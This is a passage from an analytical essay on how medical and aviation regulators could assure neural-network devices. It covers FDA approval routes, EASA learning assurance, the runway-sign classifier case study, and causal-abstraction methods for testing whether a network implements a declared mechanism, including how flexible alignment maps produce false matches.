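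Even final guidance would only make recommendations, and the items on this list would not amount to a declared mechanism. Both skull networks had the same architecture, the arrangement of layers that a designer chooses before training, so describing it would not distinguish them. Testing in representative groups is more useful, because a shortcut often works worse for some patients than for others. Such testing would expose a classifier that relied on chest drains if the manufacturer thought to test untreated patients as a separate group.

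Manufacturers had taken 1,451 learned devices through this process by the end of 2025, including a record 295 that year, according to a vendor's press release, PR Urgent News' *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026). *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoping review which found that only 9.0% of the public documents on these devices included a prospective post-market surveillance study, which follows a device forward in time once hospitals are using it. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without mentioning it in those documents. But the FDA doesn't seem to regard the matter as settled. Malek, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, reports that in September 2025 the agency asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use.

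Manufacturers also want to keep improving a network after approval. Ordinarily, a significant change to a device requires a new application. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the original application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without applying again. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August of that year.

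A plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain its classifier on images from a new scanner, provided that the classifier's scores on a fixed test set don't fall. Retraining can alter any of the weights, so the classifier might start to rely on a mark that the new scanner leaves on its images and still reach the required scores. If the manufacturer had proved that the original classifier implemented a declared mechanism, the proof would cover only the old weights. A rule that required such proof would therefore have to require it again after each retraining, perhaps as one of the tests in the plan.

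### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Drug approval is a counterexample to premise 1, the claim that established regimes require a trace. In the United States, a company can get a drug approved without knowing how it works. The company needs substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug is effective, and evidence that it is safe enough for its intended use. If nobody knows the mechanism, the company has to say so in the mechanism-of-action section of the prescribing information. Lithium, which the FDA approved for mania in 1970, is still sold with such a statement.

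A randomised controlled trial can show that a drug works even if nobody can explain how. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, so the groups differ systematically only in their treatment. If patients on the drug do better by more than luck would explain, the drug helped them. Trials are usually too small to detect rare harms, so companies must also report adverse reactions after approval, and the FDA can demand new warnings or withdraw the drug.

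Doctors have good reason to trust trials over mechanisms. In the 1980s they knew that people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so many prescribed them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients taking the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but doctors had wrongly inferred that this would save lives. A regulator could make the same mistake by taking proof of a declared mechanism as evidence that a system will help patients.

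Training a device's software resembles drug discovery. Chemists often screen thousands of compounds and keep the ones that work, and training keeps whatever weights reduce the error. The fluid-detecting software could also be tested in a trial, as a drug is. A hospital could randomly assign patients to have their scans read with or without it, then compare their outcomes. The trial could expose a reliance on chest drains without anyone examining the network. This is a serious argument against requiring mechanism-level evidence for every learned device. Konrad and colleagues argue more broadly, proposing that regulators license each use of an AI system based on independent checks, monitoring and the power to revoke the license.

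The network differs from a drug in two other respects. First, a lithium tablet contains the same compound in every hospital and every year, whereas scanners, referral habits and the use of chest drains vary between hospitals, and the manufacturer may retrain the network under its change control plan. A trial result applies to the version that the researchers tested. Second, the network's mechanism may be as poorly understood as lithium's, but it is much easier to investigate. An engineer can record every activation, rerun the same scan, and change one number to see what happens, while pharmacologists cannot record everything a drug does in a living patient.

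Manufacturers also have to supply different evidence. Infusion pumps usually reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. Most AI devices have taken the same route. Regulators don't require a randomised trial for every new pump, and part of the reason is surely that engineers can explain how a pump works and test each part of the explanation. A classifier that takes this route faces the same lighter evidence requirements without the explanation that helps to justify them. Some manufacturers run trials of their AI devices, but 510(k) doesn't generally require them to.

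In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on devices that use AI to produce text or images. The agency describes the paper as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency might use a "competency-based approach", similar to the way doctors are evaluated. DHInsights, a health-technology site, quotes the agency's reason, which is that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on sale used generative AI in a regulated way. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper received more than 500 comments, many of which conflict.

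The discussion paper also considers a separate file on the foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which a device maker builds its product. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. A device maker that only rents access to a model could not examine its weights, so any evidence about the internals would have to come from the company that trained the model.

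Premise 1 is therefore true of pumps and avionics but not of medicine as a whole. Drug regulators accept an unknown mechanism because they get unusually strong evidence about outcomes, and a regulator of learned devices could do the same. This approach would suit a device that stays fixed for years and fails often enough for a trial to measure. If a manufacturer retrains its network every few months, a trial may be out of date before it ends, and a regulator would have more reason to ask how the network works.

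## What aviation regulators ask for when the software is learned

Premise 2 is that a learned system has something that can take the place of the design. Avionics rules are a clear test of this premise because they define the design as the low-level requirements, which come between the high-level requirements and the code. For a neural network, engineers can still write the high-level requirements and the code, but they have trouble writing the low-level requirements.

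### Where the trace breaks

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) works through a hypothetical system that uses a camera to read airport signs while the aircraft taxis. The same network could serve three versions of the system, which differ in how much harm a mistake could do.

| Version | What it does | Assurance level | Progress |
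|---|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads signs out to the pilot | D | Prototype in 2022 |
| Safety monitor | Warns of a "do not enter" sign and brakes if the pilot does not react | C | Prototype in 2023 |
| Autonomy | Guides an aircraft that taxis by itself | B or A | Described only |

The upper part of the trace is ordinary engineering. One system requirement is to recognise any sign less than 75 metres away, and the matching network requirement is to recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high in a 128 by 128 pixel image. Another requirement is to detect more than 95% of the signs correctly. An auditor can follow these links in both directions.

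For written software, the next step down would be low-level requirements, such as "find red or yellow rectangles, then look for text inside them". Nobody wrote such requirements for the network. Training set its weights, and no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.3 rather than 0.2. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee drafting an industry standard for learned avionics, describes the low-level design that the machine develops as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

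Level D does not call for low-level requirements, so this break is not a problem there. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that the flight-bag version could meet every objective. They used 500 images from a flight simulator, 30% of them for testing, plus about 50 frames from real taxiing videos. The network scored above 99% on the combined test images.

In a follow-up paper, *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues examined 23 of the objectives that level C adds. They met 14 directly and covered four more by testing the model instead of the finished object code. They justified the last five by the way they had arranged the system's parts.

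One of the 14 objectives was to develop low-level requirements, and the researchers met it by counting the trained network as those requirements. They then tested the network to show that it complied with the higher-level requirements. This satisfies the objective's wording, but comparing a network with itself cannot reveal a mistake, so the low-level requirements no longer serve as an independent check.

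The researchers called it "practically infeasible" to identify the network's derived requirements, which correspond to the half-second delay in the fire example, and they didn't claim to have restored the trace. For example, training might produce a network that treats any red rectangle as a mandatory sign. That is effectively a design decision, and the engineers who assess the aircraft's safety should know about it, but nobody can tell them because nobody made the decision or knows about it.

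Structural coverage doesn't help either. In the fire example, it exposed a forgotten maintenance command because no test had reached that line of code. A network has few such lines to miss, since the same multiplications run for every image. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. Any reliance on red rectangles would be spread over weights that the network also uses for other things. Researchers have proposed finer measures, based on which neurons the tests activate and how strongly, but Dmitriev and colleagues thought these needed more study before anyone could assign them to assurance levels.

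### What European guidance puts there instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. In it, EASA keeps requirements for the system as a whole but accepts the need for a different approach, which it calls *learning assurance*, where the "design-level layers" depend on learning. Learning assurance consists of planned steps to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements, generalises to new inputs and is robust.

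These steps change the order of work. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements through design to code and back up through the matching tests. For a learned component they draw a W, which is two Vs side by side. The first runs down from the component's requirements to the data and training, then up through tests of the trained model, so that engineers verify what it has learned before anyone installs it. The second runs down through the model's implementation in software or hardware for the aircraft, then up through tests of the finished system.

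Everything in the first half of the W depends on the *operational design domain*, the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. For the sign reader, it might cover brightness, weather, camera height and distance to the sign. Some ranges can depend on others. For example, the maximum permitted distance might be shorter in fog. Developers use the domain to choose training data and, once the aircraft is in service, to check whether incoming images fall inside it.

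According to a personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposed third issue of EASA's paper calls such domains a "proxy" for traceability. The proxy is much weaker than traceability itself, because an investigator can use it to establish that an output arose under conditions the manufacturer had planned for, but not which rule produced it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also describes EASA's guidance as limited on how to derive the conditions for the component from those for the whole system, and the conditions for the network from those for the component.

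The airport-sign project shows how tracing data to requirements can help a reviewer find mistakes. For the level C version, the researchers required images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tagged the images so that a tool could link each one to the requirements it served. A reviewer can then see, for example, that the system has to recognise signs up to 75 metres away, but the data requirements cover only 10 to 16 metres. The researchers chose their system-level numbers arbitrarily, but in a real project this would be a serious gap.

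Such a list can also look more complete than it is. The conditions allow 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, but the first network's dataset had only 500 images. A dataset could meet every requirement without including a distant sign in fog at dusk. More fundamentally, the trace ends at the images, so it shows that the network was trained on red signs in the rain, but not whether it learned to recognise the signs or just the colour.

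EASA wants applicants to provide measurable bounds on how well a model will perform on inputs it hasn't seen. In the simplest case, if a fixed model makes no errors on n test cases drawn independently from the conditions it will face, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. With 150 images, the bound is 2%. To support an error rate of one in a million, a manufacturer would need about three million images without an error.

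How the cases are drawn matters as much as their number. Most of the airport-sign test images came from a simulator, and the researchers studied the network's failures on the test data and retrained it several times. Those images helped shape the model, so this simple bound would not apply to them. A bound also doesn't cover conditions outside the ones sampled, where a shortcut is most likely to fail.

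### Explanations for engineers and explanations for pilots

EASA also asks for two kinds of explainability. *Operational explainability* gives the pilot or air traffic controller the right amount of information at the right moment. For example, a system that reads signs might show the pilot a picture of the sign with a box around it. *Development explainability* is for engineers, the certifying authority and accident investigators. EASA says they want a "very detailed level of transparency on the inner function" of the system, so that they can find errors and relate outputs causally to inputs.

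Development explainability is the closest the European guidance comes to requiring evidence about a network's mechanism. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, as one way to provide it. A heatmap would probably highlight the sign whether the network was reading its shape or reacting to its colour. They also mention extracting rules from a network and choosing architectures that are easier to interpret. These could reveal more, but the manufacturer doesn't have to declare a mechanism in advance and then prove that the network implements it. If full insight isn't possible, EASA expects extra safety measures, so an unexplained network can still be approved.

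In the United States, the FAA seeks similar evidence, but it works out what it needs from individual projects instead of writing general guidance first. Its first notable case was a level D network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins described the network's architecture, operational design domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such material could show compliance. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so Collins had a written method to compare it with, but matching outputs would not show that the network uses that method.

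Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft industry standard because it concentrates on the development process rather than on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to address six characteristics: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended domain, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. A manufacturer could measure all of them without examining the model's activations.

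### From the trained model to the aircraft

Traceability resumes once training ends, because the trained model is a complete description of a calculation, including every number and the order of the operations. A programmer can implement that description like any other specification. The version on the aircraft must compute the same function as the version that passed its tests, a goal engineers call *semantics preservation*.

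Developers train networks on powerful computers, often in languages unsuited to avionics, and the aircraft's computer is slower and has less memory. To make a network fit, they may store its weights with fewer digits or merge some of its layers, which can slightly change its output. Suppose the system calls a sign mandatory if the sign's score exceeds 0.5. If the trained model gives a sign 0.502 and the aircraft's version gives it 0.498, only the trained model calls it mandatory. If f is the trained model and g is the aircraft's version, the manufacturer wants |f(x) − g(x)| to stay within a small tolerance for every input x in the operational design domain.

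Under EASA's guidance, the manufacturer documents each conversion and shows that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. One method is back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the same images through both versions and compare the results. Dmitriev and colleagues propose this for the sign reader, although they tested only the model itself. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft standard also calls for a check after engineers integrate the network into the larger system, because checking the hardware and software items separately can't establish that the whole model has been preserved.

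A network that relied on red rectangles would pass all of this, since the aircraft's version would rely on them too. A rule about declared mechanisms would still need this part of the trace, because researchers would probably gather their evidence from the trained model on a workstation, and a regulator would have to know that it also applied to the version that flies. Matching outputs might not be enough to show this, because a conversion that merges layers can change the intermediate steps without changing the outputs.

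### Using a part that nobody can explain

EASA concedes that "we may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'" and devotes one of the four parts of its framework to reducing the remaining risk. Engineers can add safeguards outside the network, much as a mechanical limit can restrict what an infusion pump's software makes the pump do.

The level C sign reader has such a net. The researchers added a second network with a different architecture, which a different person wrote in another programming language and trained on images from another simulator. A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares the two outputs. If both networks detect the same kind of sign in roughly the same place, the monitor passes on the first network's output. Otherwise, it marks the output invalid.

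The monitor tests whether the networks locate the sign in "roughly the same place" by measuring how much their boxes around it overlap. It divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and accepts values of 0.32 or more. This is fairly lenient, since two equal boxes score 0.33 when half of each lies inside the other. The researchers chose the threshold for usefulness rather than safety, to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

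Dmitriev and colleagues argue that, with this arrangement, each network needs only level D evidence, although the whole system is at level C. The argument depends on the networks rarely making the same mistake. If each misreads one image in 100, both will be wrong on one in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but could both be wrong on nearly one in 100 if they fail on the same foggy images. The team took sensible precautions against shared errors, but they report how closely the boxes overlapped, not how often both networks were wrong together. EASA's 2024 paper rules out lowering the assurance level of items within a learned component, which seems to exclude the step from C to D that the case study relies on.

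This kind of monitor also can't supply the right answer. If only one network detects a "do not enter" sign, the monitor withholds the output, and the automatic brake may not act. That risk is tolerable while a pilot is looking out of the window. An aircraft that taxis by itself would need another fallback, such as stopping whenever the networks disagree.

Safety nets work best where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A short conventional program could reject a recommended altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, but no short program can tell whether a network has read a sign correctly, so the sign reader needed a second network. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest another check, which uses the network's internals. Engineers would record the range of each neuron's activations on normal images and treat values outside that range in service as a warning. They wouldn't need to know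 what any neuron represents. This check gives evidence from inside the network about whether an input is unusual, but not about how the network handles it.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The concept paper is guidance that EASA can apply to individual projects. Binding rules are still in preparation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that this second proposal would connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. But EASA's (2026) list of its recent work for a conference of aviation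 authorities that September included only the first proposal.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released the proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. The new issue covers more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). The second issue dealt only with systems that assist people or work under their oversight, but the third also covers systems that operate with the human user remote or absent.

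The industry standard for learned software is late. EUROCAE and SAE, the European and American bodies responsible for it, formed a joint committee in 2019 and plan to publish the standard as ED-324 and ARP6983. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

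EASA's 2024 paper excludes learned software from the most critical jobs. At first, the agency will accept applications only if no part of a learned component is at level A or B, and it will accept only level D for models trained on unlabelled data. It set these limits because experience is limited and methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels do not exist yet. The draft industry standard also stops at level C for aircraft, but for air traffic systems it goes one level higher than EASA's paper.

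EASA has not announced lifting this limit, and it did not mention the subject in its June announcement or its September summary. The third issue was still only a proposal in September, so the 2024 position is the latest that EASA has settled. According to mefby, the proposed issue would let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure could be catastrophic. If the final version kept both provisions, some functions now at level B might become eligible at level C.

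### What now stands where the design used to be

Aviation, the strictest of the regimes considered here, has so far used data, performance bounds and architecture in place of a design. None of the guidance described above requires a manufacturer to declare a mechanism and prove that the weights implement it. When Dmitriev and colleagues compared the level C objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance, they found no counterpart in the guidance to the objectives on tracing low-level requirements upwards, identifying derived requirements or measuring structural coverage. EASA's September 2026 summary describes transparency as information about a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The wording of the FAA's 2024 roadmap comes closer to requiring a declared mechanism. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, certification will require AI decisions to be traceable to requirements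 and open to human understanding or oversight, which could allow a system that people supervise without understanding.

Regulators don't seem to consider the replacements as good as a design. If they did, they would have little reason to stop at level C. But they haven't asked for mechanisms to close the gap, and better bounds or longer experience in service might persuade them to go beyond that level. Premise 2 therefore remains possible. A declared mechanism would fit the role of a design better than a file of weights does, but no aviation regulator has yet tested whether a mechanism can fill that role.

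A manufacturer could keep the declaration independent of the finished network by writing down the mechanism first and building the model around it. EASA reports that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants further, from machine learning back to knowledge-based AI, which draws conclusions from facts and rules that people can read.

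## What it means for a network to implement a declared mechanism

A provider that writes its declaration before training still has to show that the finished network works as declared. That requires a definition of "implements" that some networks fail to meet, which is premise 3. A definition based on outputs alone would be too weak, since both skull networks would satisfy the same declaration, and one that compared every weight would be so strong that only a copy of the network would satisfy it. Under *causal abstraction*, which lies between the two, a network roughly implements an algorithm if changing part of the network affects the output in the same way as changing the matching part of the algorithm.

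### Swapping one intermediate value

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Suppose the provider declares that the network computes S = x + y and then S + z, and that a particular group of neurons holds S. The network might instead compute T = y + z and then x + T, with T in those neurons. Both procedures give the right sum for all 1,000 possible inputs, so an inspector who sees only inputs and outputs can't distinguish them.

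An inspector with access to the activations can tell whether a group of neurons holds S = x + y or T = y + z. The inspector first runs the network on a *source* input, (4, 5, 7), and records the activations of those neurons. The inspector then runs it on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3), overwrites those neurons with the recorded activations partway through, and lets the network finish. This is an *interchange intervention*, or swap. If the neurons hold S, they now contain 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the base's z, 3, to get 12. If they hold T, they contain 5 + 7 = 12, and the network adds the base's x, 1, to get 13.

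| What the neurons hold | Value taken from the source | What the network still adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y, as declared | 9 | z = 3 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | x = 1 | 13 |
| The whole sum | 16 | Nothing | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | None | Everything, as usual | 6 |

Some swaps cannot distinguish the two procedures. Geiger and colleagues use (4, 5, 6) as the source in their illustration, and with that source both procedures give 12, because 9 + 3 = 1 + 11. The same thing happens whenever x and z change by the same amount from base to source, which is true of 67,000 of the million possible pairs of base and source. A network that used T would therefore match the declaration on 6.7% of all swaps, and an inspector who tried only those swaps would pass it.

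The inspector also has to check the rest of the declaration. Some other neurons should hold z, and taking their activations from the source should give 1 + 2 + 7 = 10. A computer can try every swap in moments when the inputs are three digits, but inspectors could try only a sample of the swaps for X-rays.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two language models that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A logical algorithm had generated the right answers, so the researchers could check whether either model had learned something like it. One model, based on Google's BERT, scored 88% on the task, and its internals partly matched the algorithm. The other, an older design, scored 46% and showed no such match. A network can therefore fail this test, although in this case ordinary testing would also have exposed the failing model through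 its low accuracy.

### The definition in symbols

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the algorithm A and the network N as models of the same kind. Each is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. Here the algorithm's variables are x, y, z, S and the output, and the network's are its inputs, activations and output. An alignment assigns each algorithm variable its own group of network variables and translates the group's values into values of that variable. It can leave out some network variables. The definition needs these groups because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement between two models under matching changes does not by itself show where in the network each variable is.

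Let A_S(b, s) be the algorithm's output on base b when S has the value it takes on source s. Let N_S(b, s) be the network's output on b when the neurons aligned with S have the activations they take on s. The network matches the declaration at S if

N_S(b, s) = A_S(b, s) for every b and s.

In the example, A_S((1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 7)) = 12. The network implements the whole algorithm only if the same holds for every other intermediate variable and for swaps of several variables at once.

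Trained networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If D is the set of base and source pairs that they try,

accuracy = (number of pairs in D for which N_S(b, s) = A_S(b, s)) ÷ (number of pairs in D).

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and this becomes ordinary accuracy.

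Networks also seldom store each variable in its own neurons. Suppose a network stores two numbers, p and q, in two neurons whose activations are p cos 20° + q sin 20° and q cos 20° − p sin 20°. Overwriting either neuron would change both numbers. But because the activations are a rotation of p and q, an inspector can rotate them back by 20°, replace only p, and rotate them forward again.

The *alignment map*, φ, specifies which part of the network stands for which variable, including any such change of coordinates. It has to be reversible. If h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, the inspector computes φ(h_b) and φ(h_s), copies the coordinates for S from φ(h_s) into φ(h_b), and applies φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations.

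Researchers usually train the map φ. They choose an algorithm, try many swaps, and adjust φ until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a case where training the map was necessary. A network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that matched this algorithm, but they found a match after rotating one layer's activations.

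This training is also the method's weak point, because if researchers adjust the map until the network matches the algorithm, the match may come from the map rather than the network.

### Maps that do the network's work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the alignment map, any network can match any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are. It also assumes that each layer's activations contain enough information to identify the input, and that for each possible output, some setting of those activations produces it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must perform the task correctly. The paper argues that these assumptions are reasonable for the networks people use.

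The adding network shows why the result holds. Suppose it uses T, but one of its layers still contains enough information to identify all three digits. An unrestricted φ can compute x + y from that information and store it in a coordinate labelled S. After the swap, the coordinates combine S = 9 from the source with z = 3 from the base, and φ⁻¹ can map them to whatever activations make the network output 12. The network then gives the declared answer although it never computed S, because the map did the addition.

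Researchers can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name the recipient, Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a flexible enough map, untrained language models with random weights matched this algorithm on 100% of swaps at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights.

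Geiger and colleagues (2025) connect such results to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose definitions make computation trivial, because with enough freedom in matching physical states to a program's steps, almost anything runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues therefore propose defining implementation relative to a "suitable class" of maps, which avoids triviality only if someone can say which class is suitable.

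### Parasite features

Linear maps, such as rotations, are the obvious choice because they can turn and stretch the space of activations but can't look up a separate answer for each combination of values. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can produce false matches too.

One thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". In one layer, some direction (a fixed combination of neurons) controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The experiment then adds to that layer a neuron that takes the value −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model writes exactly what the original did.

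Suppose someone declares that this model uses singular verbs for men and plural verbs for women. To support this absurd claim, they swap activations along a direction at 45° to both the gender neuron and the number direction. To use invented values, let a sentence about a man have gender −1 and number −0.5, let a sentence about a woman have gender +1 and number −0.5, and let the model write "are" whenever number is above zero. Replacing the man's value along the diagonal with the woman's raises both of his sentence's coordinates by 1, to gender 0 and number +0.5, so the model now writes "the man are". The swap carried information from the inert gender neuron into the number direction, which affects the verb, although nothing in the model itself connects the two. Sutter and colleagues call such a false match a *parasite feature*.

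The algebra shows how much freedom a linear map allows. Swapping one coordinate changes the base's activations to

h = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w.

The swap measures the difference between the two inputs along the direction r, then moves the base in the direction w. For a rotation, r and w are the same, so a false match needs a compromise direction, such as the diagonal. For other linear maps they can differ, so r can pick out gender while w points mostly along number. Sutter and colleagues prove that a false match exists whenever one direction separates two kinds of input, another controls the output, and the separation is large enough compared with the spread within each kind. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

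The search for parasite features in real models began with a test of the gender claim on Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights. The map was a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. Using this map to swap the subject's gender strongly changed the model's choice between singular and plural verbs across layers, while rotations alone worked less consistently. This particular declaration would not mislead a regulator, because the model normally writes "the woman is".

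The second experiment is more worrying because the declaration was plausible. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answers 99.1% of two-digit additions correctly, and researchers had suggested that it carries the one. To add 27 and 64, it would add one to the tens digit because 7 + 4 exceeds 9, which gives 91. Replacing its carry value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should turn 91 into 81. Rotations had failed to locate a carry in this model. With the slightly more flexible map, swaps at layer 20 produced the declared effect, so a provider might well have reported success.

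Two further checks suggest the match was false. First, Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map had found, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. About 45% of two-digit sums need a carry, so if the model had relied on those dimensions for carrying, many of these sums should have gone wrong. Second, they trained similar maps to make the supposed carry worth each amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and every amount worked on at least 96.6% of swaps. A method that can just as easily find a carry worth 3, which would turn 91 into 88, provides little evidence for a carry worth 10.

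Neither check is conclusive. Language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model wasn't using them. Llama may also store a carry in a form that no linear map can isolate. The experiment discredits the evidence for the declaration but doesn't show that the declaration is false.

### Several mechanisms that all pass

An inspector can end up with too many mechanisms even without a false match. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true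 without the second, or the second without the first.

Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on this network. Both matched it on every swap, and each did so in several places. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, first finding circuits that do the task and then interpreting them. Many circuits made no errors, and each had several consistent interpretations. The criteria researchers use therefore did not single out one mechanism, even when the network met them perfectly.

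The size of the task probably explains part of this. Exclusive or has four possible inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source, and a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. The adding network has a million pairs, and a network that used T would fail on 93.3% of them if the inspector had chosen the neurons in advance. But a larger task doesn't remove the problem, since Llama's supposed carry passed even though there were thousands of possible sums.

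A regulator also may not need a unique mechanism. Two descriptions can both be true if one is more detailed, as with the networks for clock arithmetic. Méloux and colleagues counted only explanations that conflict, but they also discuss a pragmatic position that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. A regulator mainly needs to know whether a mechanism it would reject also passes. If an X-ray classifier matches both "measures the angle at the edge of the lung" and "detects a mark left by the scanner", the provider has shown nothing useful. If it matches two ways of measuring the angle, the regulator may not care which is right.

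### Ways to make the test stricter

Limiting the maps is the most direct response to the proof that any network can match any algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama does arithmetic, uses only orthogonal maps, such as rotations, and defines a match relative to a stated set of input pairs. One reason to expect variables to be stored linearly is that later layers can easily use information in that form. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do so.

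If Llama does have a non-linear carry, a provider that truthfully declared it would fail a test limited to rotations. A test that allowed looser maps would pass that provider, but also others whose declarations were false. Sutter and colleagues concluded in 2025 that there is no principled way to make this trade-off. Their later work on parasite features adds to the difficulty, because even maps slightly looser than rotations created false matches.

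Testing on new inputs helps detect maps that have memorised their training examples. In the mango task, the flexible map scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. But new inputs don't reliably expose parasite features. In another of their experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make Llama judge a review by its topic, so that entertainment counted as positive and food as negative. They trained it on nouns such as "movie" and "dinner", then tested it on new adjectives and new nouns such as "concert" and "breakfast". Swaps that changed the topic still made the intended judgement 37 times more probable, on average, relative to the alternative. The map used a real difference between the topics and a real way to change the judgement, and both exist for new words too.

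Requiring several methods to agree is more promising. The swaps supported the claim that Llama uses a carry, but the ablation and the attempt to find carries of other sizes did not. An inspector could also run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. A match there would show that the map is too flexible. Sutter and colleagues suggest also checking where ordinary inputs lie. In Pythia, sentences with plural subjects lie in the region where the model writes plural verbs, even without a swap. In the gender experiment, every sentence started in the singular region, and only the swap moved any of them out.

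Researchers disagree about how suspicious to be of a swap that works in an unexpected way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) described an "interpretability illusion" in which swapping along a mixture of two directions changes the output, as in the gender example. The first direction differs between inputs but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it doesn't normally vary but would change the output if it did. They considered such a swap unfaithful because it uses a part of the activations that the rest of the network ignores.

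Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended these interventions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. According to the summary in *Parasite Features*, they argued that a genuine variable may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Suppose a network stores a value across three neurons and the next layer uses only two of them. Swapping that value requires changing all three, and the variable is still real even though the third neuron has no effect. This seems right, so an inspector shouldn't reject a provider's evidence just because some of the swapped activations have no effect.

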